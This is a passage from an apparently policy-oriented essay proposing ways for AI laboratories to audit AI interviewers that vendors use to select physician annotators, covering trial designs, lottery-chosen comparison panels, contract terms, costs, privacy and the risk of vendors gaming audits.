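There are good precedents outside AI for testing a selection procedure by admitting some people who fail it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces gave a qualifying examination to well over a million young men, and admitted about 1,000 applicants to pilot training whatever their scores. Those who had failed the examination turned out to be poor prospects. Dutch medical schools once admitted some applicants by lottery after rejecting them in a selection procedure, which let researchers follow people who would normally never have enrolled (*Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students*). *The effect of curriculum sample selection for medical school* (De Visser, Fluit and colleagues, 2016) examines such a group at Radboud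 University Medical Center. The selection procedure there resembled micro1's annotation test, because applicants took an online course and then an exam like those in early medical school. No vendor appears to have published a similar study of annotators.

Trials also have weaknesses. Senior experts may decline them more often than others, so the vendor should report how many people at each score level accepted. People may also work more carefully in a five-hour trial than over five months of work. A trial in which physicians grade treatment plans would be weak evidence of whether they write good rubrics.

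### Panels chosen by AI, by people and by lottery

A trial shows whether candidates with better scores do better work, but it may not show whether a panel shares the interviewing model's mistakes. To look for shared mistakes, a laboratory and a vendor could compare three panels of 50 physicians from the same pool of applicants. The AI interviewer chooses one panel, and human interviewers choose another. A lottery draws the third from all applicants who have a verified license and passed a basic test that no language model scored. A physician chosen by two methods counts toward both panels.

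Everyone, including the people in the lottery, must have completed the AI interview. The Dutch researchers had reason to suspect that students who volunteer for a selection procedure do better than those who only enter a lottery. If the vendor filled the lottery panel with people who had refused the interview, the comparison would measure willingness to be interviewed as well as the choice of interviewer.

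All three panels judge the same 200 chatbot answers. Half contain errors that specialists have confirmed, and the auditor selects them so that the interviewing model misses 50 of the errors and catches the other 50. The other half concern questions on which physicians legitimately disagree. An invented result for the confirmed errors shows why the distinction is useful:

| Share of errors caught | Errors the model misses | Errors the model catches | All errors |
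| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel chosen by AI | 55% | 85% | 70% |
| Panel chosen by lottery | 62% | 75% | 68.5% |

The AI's panel looks slightly better overall but is worse at catching the errors the laboratory most needs people to catch. If individual physicians' scores on each set of 50 have a standard deviation of 10 points, two panels of 50 physicians have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 5.6 points.

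On the contested questions, the auditor measures how often each panel agrees with the model that conducted the interviews. If the lottery panel agrees 50 percent of the time and the AI's panel 58 percent, the interviews have shifted the feedback 8 percentage points toward the model's views. The laboratory is then getting a different sample of professional opinion from the one it thought it was buying, though this doesn't make the feedback wrong, since neither side of these questions is known to be right.

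Human recruiters may also select people who agree with them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI screened about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, mainly by how closely their judgments matched the developers' own when flagging sensitive content and ranking answers. A panel chosen this way might be as biased toward its recruiters' views as an AI-chosen panel is toward the model's, so the lottery panel is the better baseline.

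If a model helps to grade the panels' written explanations, the auditor should first test it on explanations whose quality is known. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested model judges this way. Without seeing the right answer, the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and incorrect ones 2.32. This 1.59-point gap is real but much smaller than the full range of the scale, and when the researchers used the judges to set the scale, they let them see the correct answers.

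At three minutes per answer, 150 physicians would work a total of 1,500 hours, which would cost $150,000 at $100 an hour. Having people interview 500 applicants would add about $10,000. The laboratory would offset some of this cost because it can use the verdicts on contested questions as ordinary training feedback. It could also train a small model on each panel's feedback, as Ali and colleagues did with demographic groups, to see whether the difference between panels persists after training.

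This design is a proposal. Researchers have tested its parts separately, but no published study appears to have compared annotator panels chosen in these three ways.

### Who can run each audit

Vendors hold most of the data, but a laboratory with the right contract could do much of the work itself:

| Audit | Who can run it | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat scoring | The vendor, or a client with transcripts and access to the scoring system | Ten interview answers in the *Scale Collapse* audit |
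| Matched answers | The vendor, or an outsider whom it lets submit answers | Résumé summaries by Xu and colleagues; Alsayed's invented interviews |
| Rescoring with other models | The vendor, or anyone with transcripts and the rubric | Sunkavalli's essays |
| Blind expert rescoring | Preferably a client or outside auditor | 60 micro1 transcripts |
| Paid trials | The vendor recruits, outsiders grade | Pilot training and Dutch medical schools |
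| Three panels | A laboratory and a vendor together | None for the full design |

Ordinary employers would struggle to carry out these audits. *Evaluating and Selecting AI Vendors*, a checklist for heads of human resources, warns that organizations often lack the expertise to vet AI tools and end up trusting the vendor. AI laboratories test models as part of their regular work, so they can't cite a lack of expertise as a reason to do the same.

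### What a laboratory could ask for by contract

A laboratory is a large customer and can ask for terms that no applicant could get. The most useful would be:

- The name and version of every model that takes part in selection, including those that transcribe speech, write questions and grade the annotation test.
- A change log with the date of each change to a model, prompt, rubric or pass mark, and the scores of a fixed set of transcripts before and after it.
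- The distribution of scores in each specialty, for everyone who completed the interview. The laboratory could then see whether scores bunch at the pass mark, and correct for range restriction in its own data on annotators.
- The number of appeals, how many a person reviewed and how many succeeded. If a third succeed, the interviewer probably makes many mistakes. A low number of appeals proves little if candidates can't see their transcripts.
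- The right to have an auditor draw a random sample of transcripts, including those of rejected candidates. Labelbox already shows customers the interviews of people it accepted.

The contract should also keep the interviewing model separate from the model in training. At a minimum, the vendor would agree not to use the client's model, or a related one, to interview experts. The same rule should cover any model that writes the annotation test's answer key or reviews finished feedback.

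Models from different brands can still make the same errors, so the laboratory should measure the overlap between its own model and the vendor's AI interviewer. It could give both models 300 specialist questions with known answers and count how often they choose the same wrong one, compared with what chance would produce. Once the laboratory knows which interviewer the vendor uses, it can run this test itself without revealing anything about an unreleased model. The vendor can then choose the interviewer with fewer shared errors, unless it is much less accurate. In that case, it might be better to keep the stronger interviewer and add a human interview for the shortlist and for some of the people the AI rejected.

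Laboratories would have to disclose more as well. According to *Decoding Alignment*, OpenAI described how it selected annotators for InstructGPT but published no further information for GPT-4 or later work.

### Objections

A large vendor could easily afford all six audits. On these assumptions, they cost about $340,000 together, which is what Mercor was paying its contractors every two hours in August 2026. That is a serious sum for a company with 200 annotators, but the four audits that use transcripts or written answers cost about $22,000, excluding staff time. A laboratory could pay for the other two, since it bears most of the harm from poor feedback.

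Privacy is a better reason to hesitate. A transcript can reveal a candidate's employer, health or immigration status even without a name, and rescoring it with other developers' models sends it to more companies. Vendors can remove identifying details and use models that run on their own computers. They should also ask candidates for permission to use interviews in audits, separately from permission to train on them. Published research offers little guidance. Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on AI recruitment and found that none directly evaluated privacy.

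Vendors may also worry that auditors will leak their questions. An auditor can use retired questions, and a leak matters less if the vendor's interviewer writes new questions for each candidate. The published report needs to include only the method and the results. The items with known answers are more sensitive, because a model that has seen them in training will look better than it is. Sunkavalli checked for this by giving models the first 150 words of an essay and measuring how closely their continuations matched the original. The check flagged none of the 22 combinations tested.

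The hardest problem to prevent is vendors gaming the audit. A vendor could tune its interviewer to the fixed transcripts, repeat an audit until the result looks good, or publish only the favorable results. To reduce this risk, the auditor, not the vendor, should draw the sample, and some of the matched answers should be new each time. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data, then reported the tests that failed, and a contract could require the same. An auditor could also send prepared answers through the ordinary application page, with the vendor's general consent but without telling it when, so that the interviewer could not treat them differently from a real candidate's answers.
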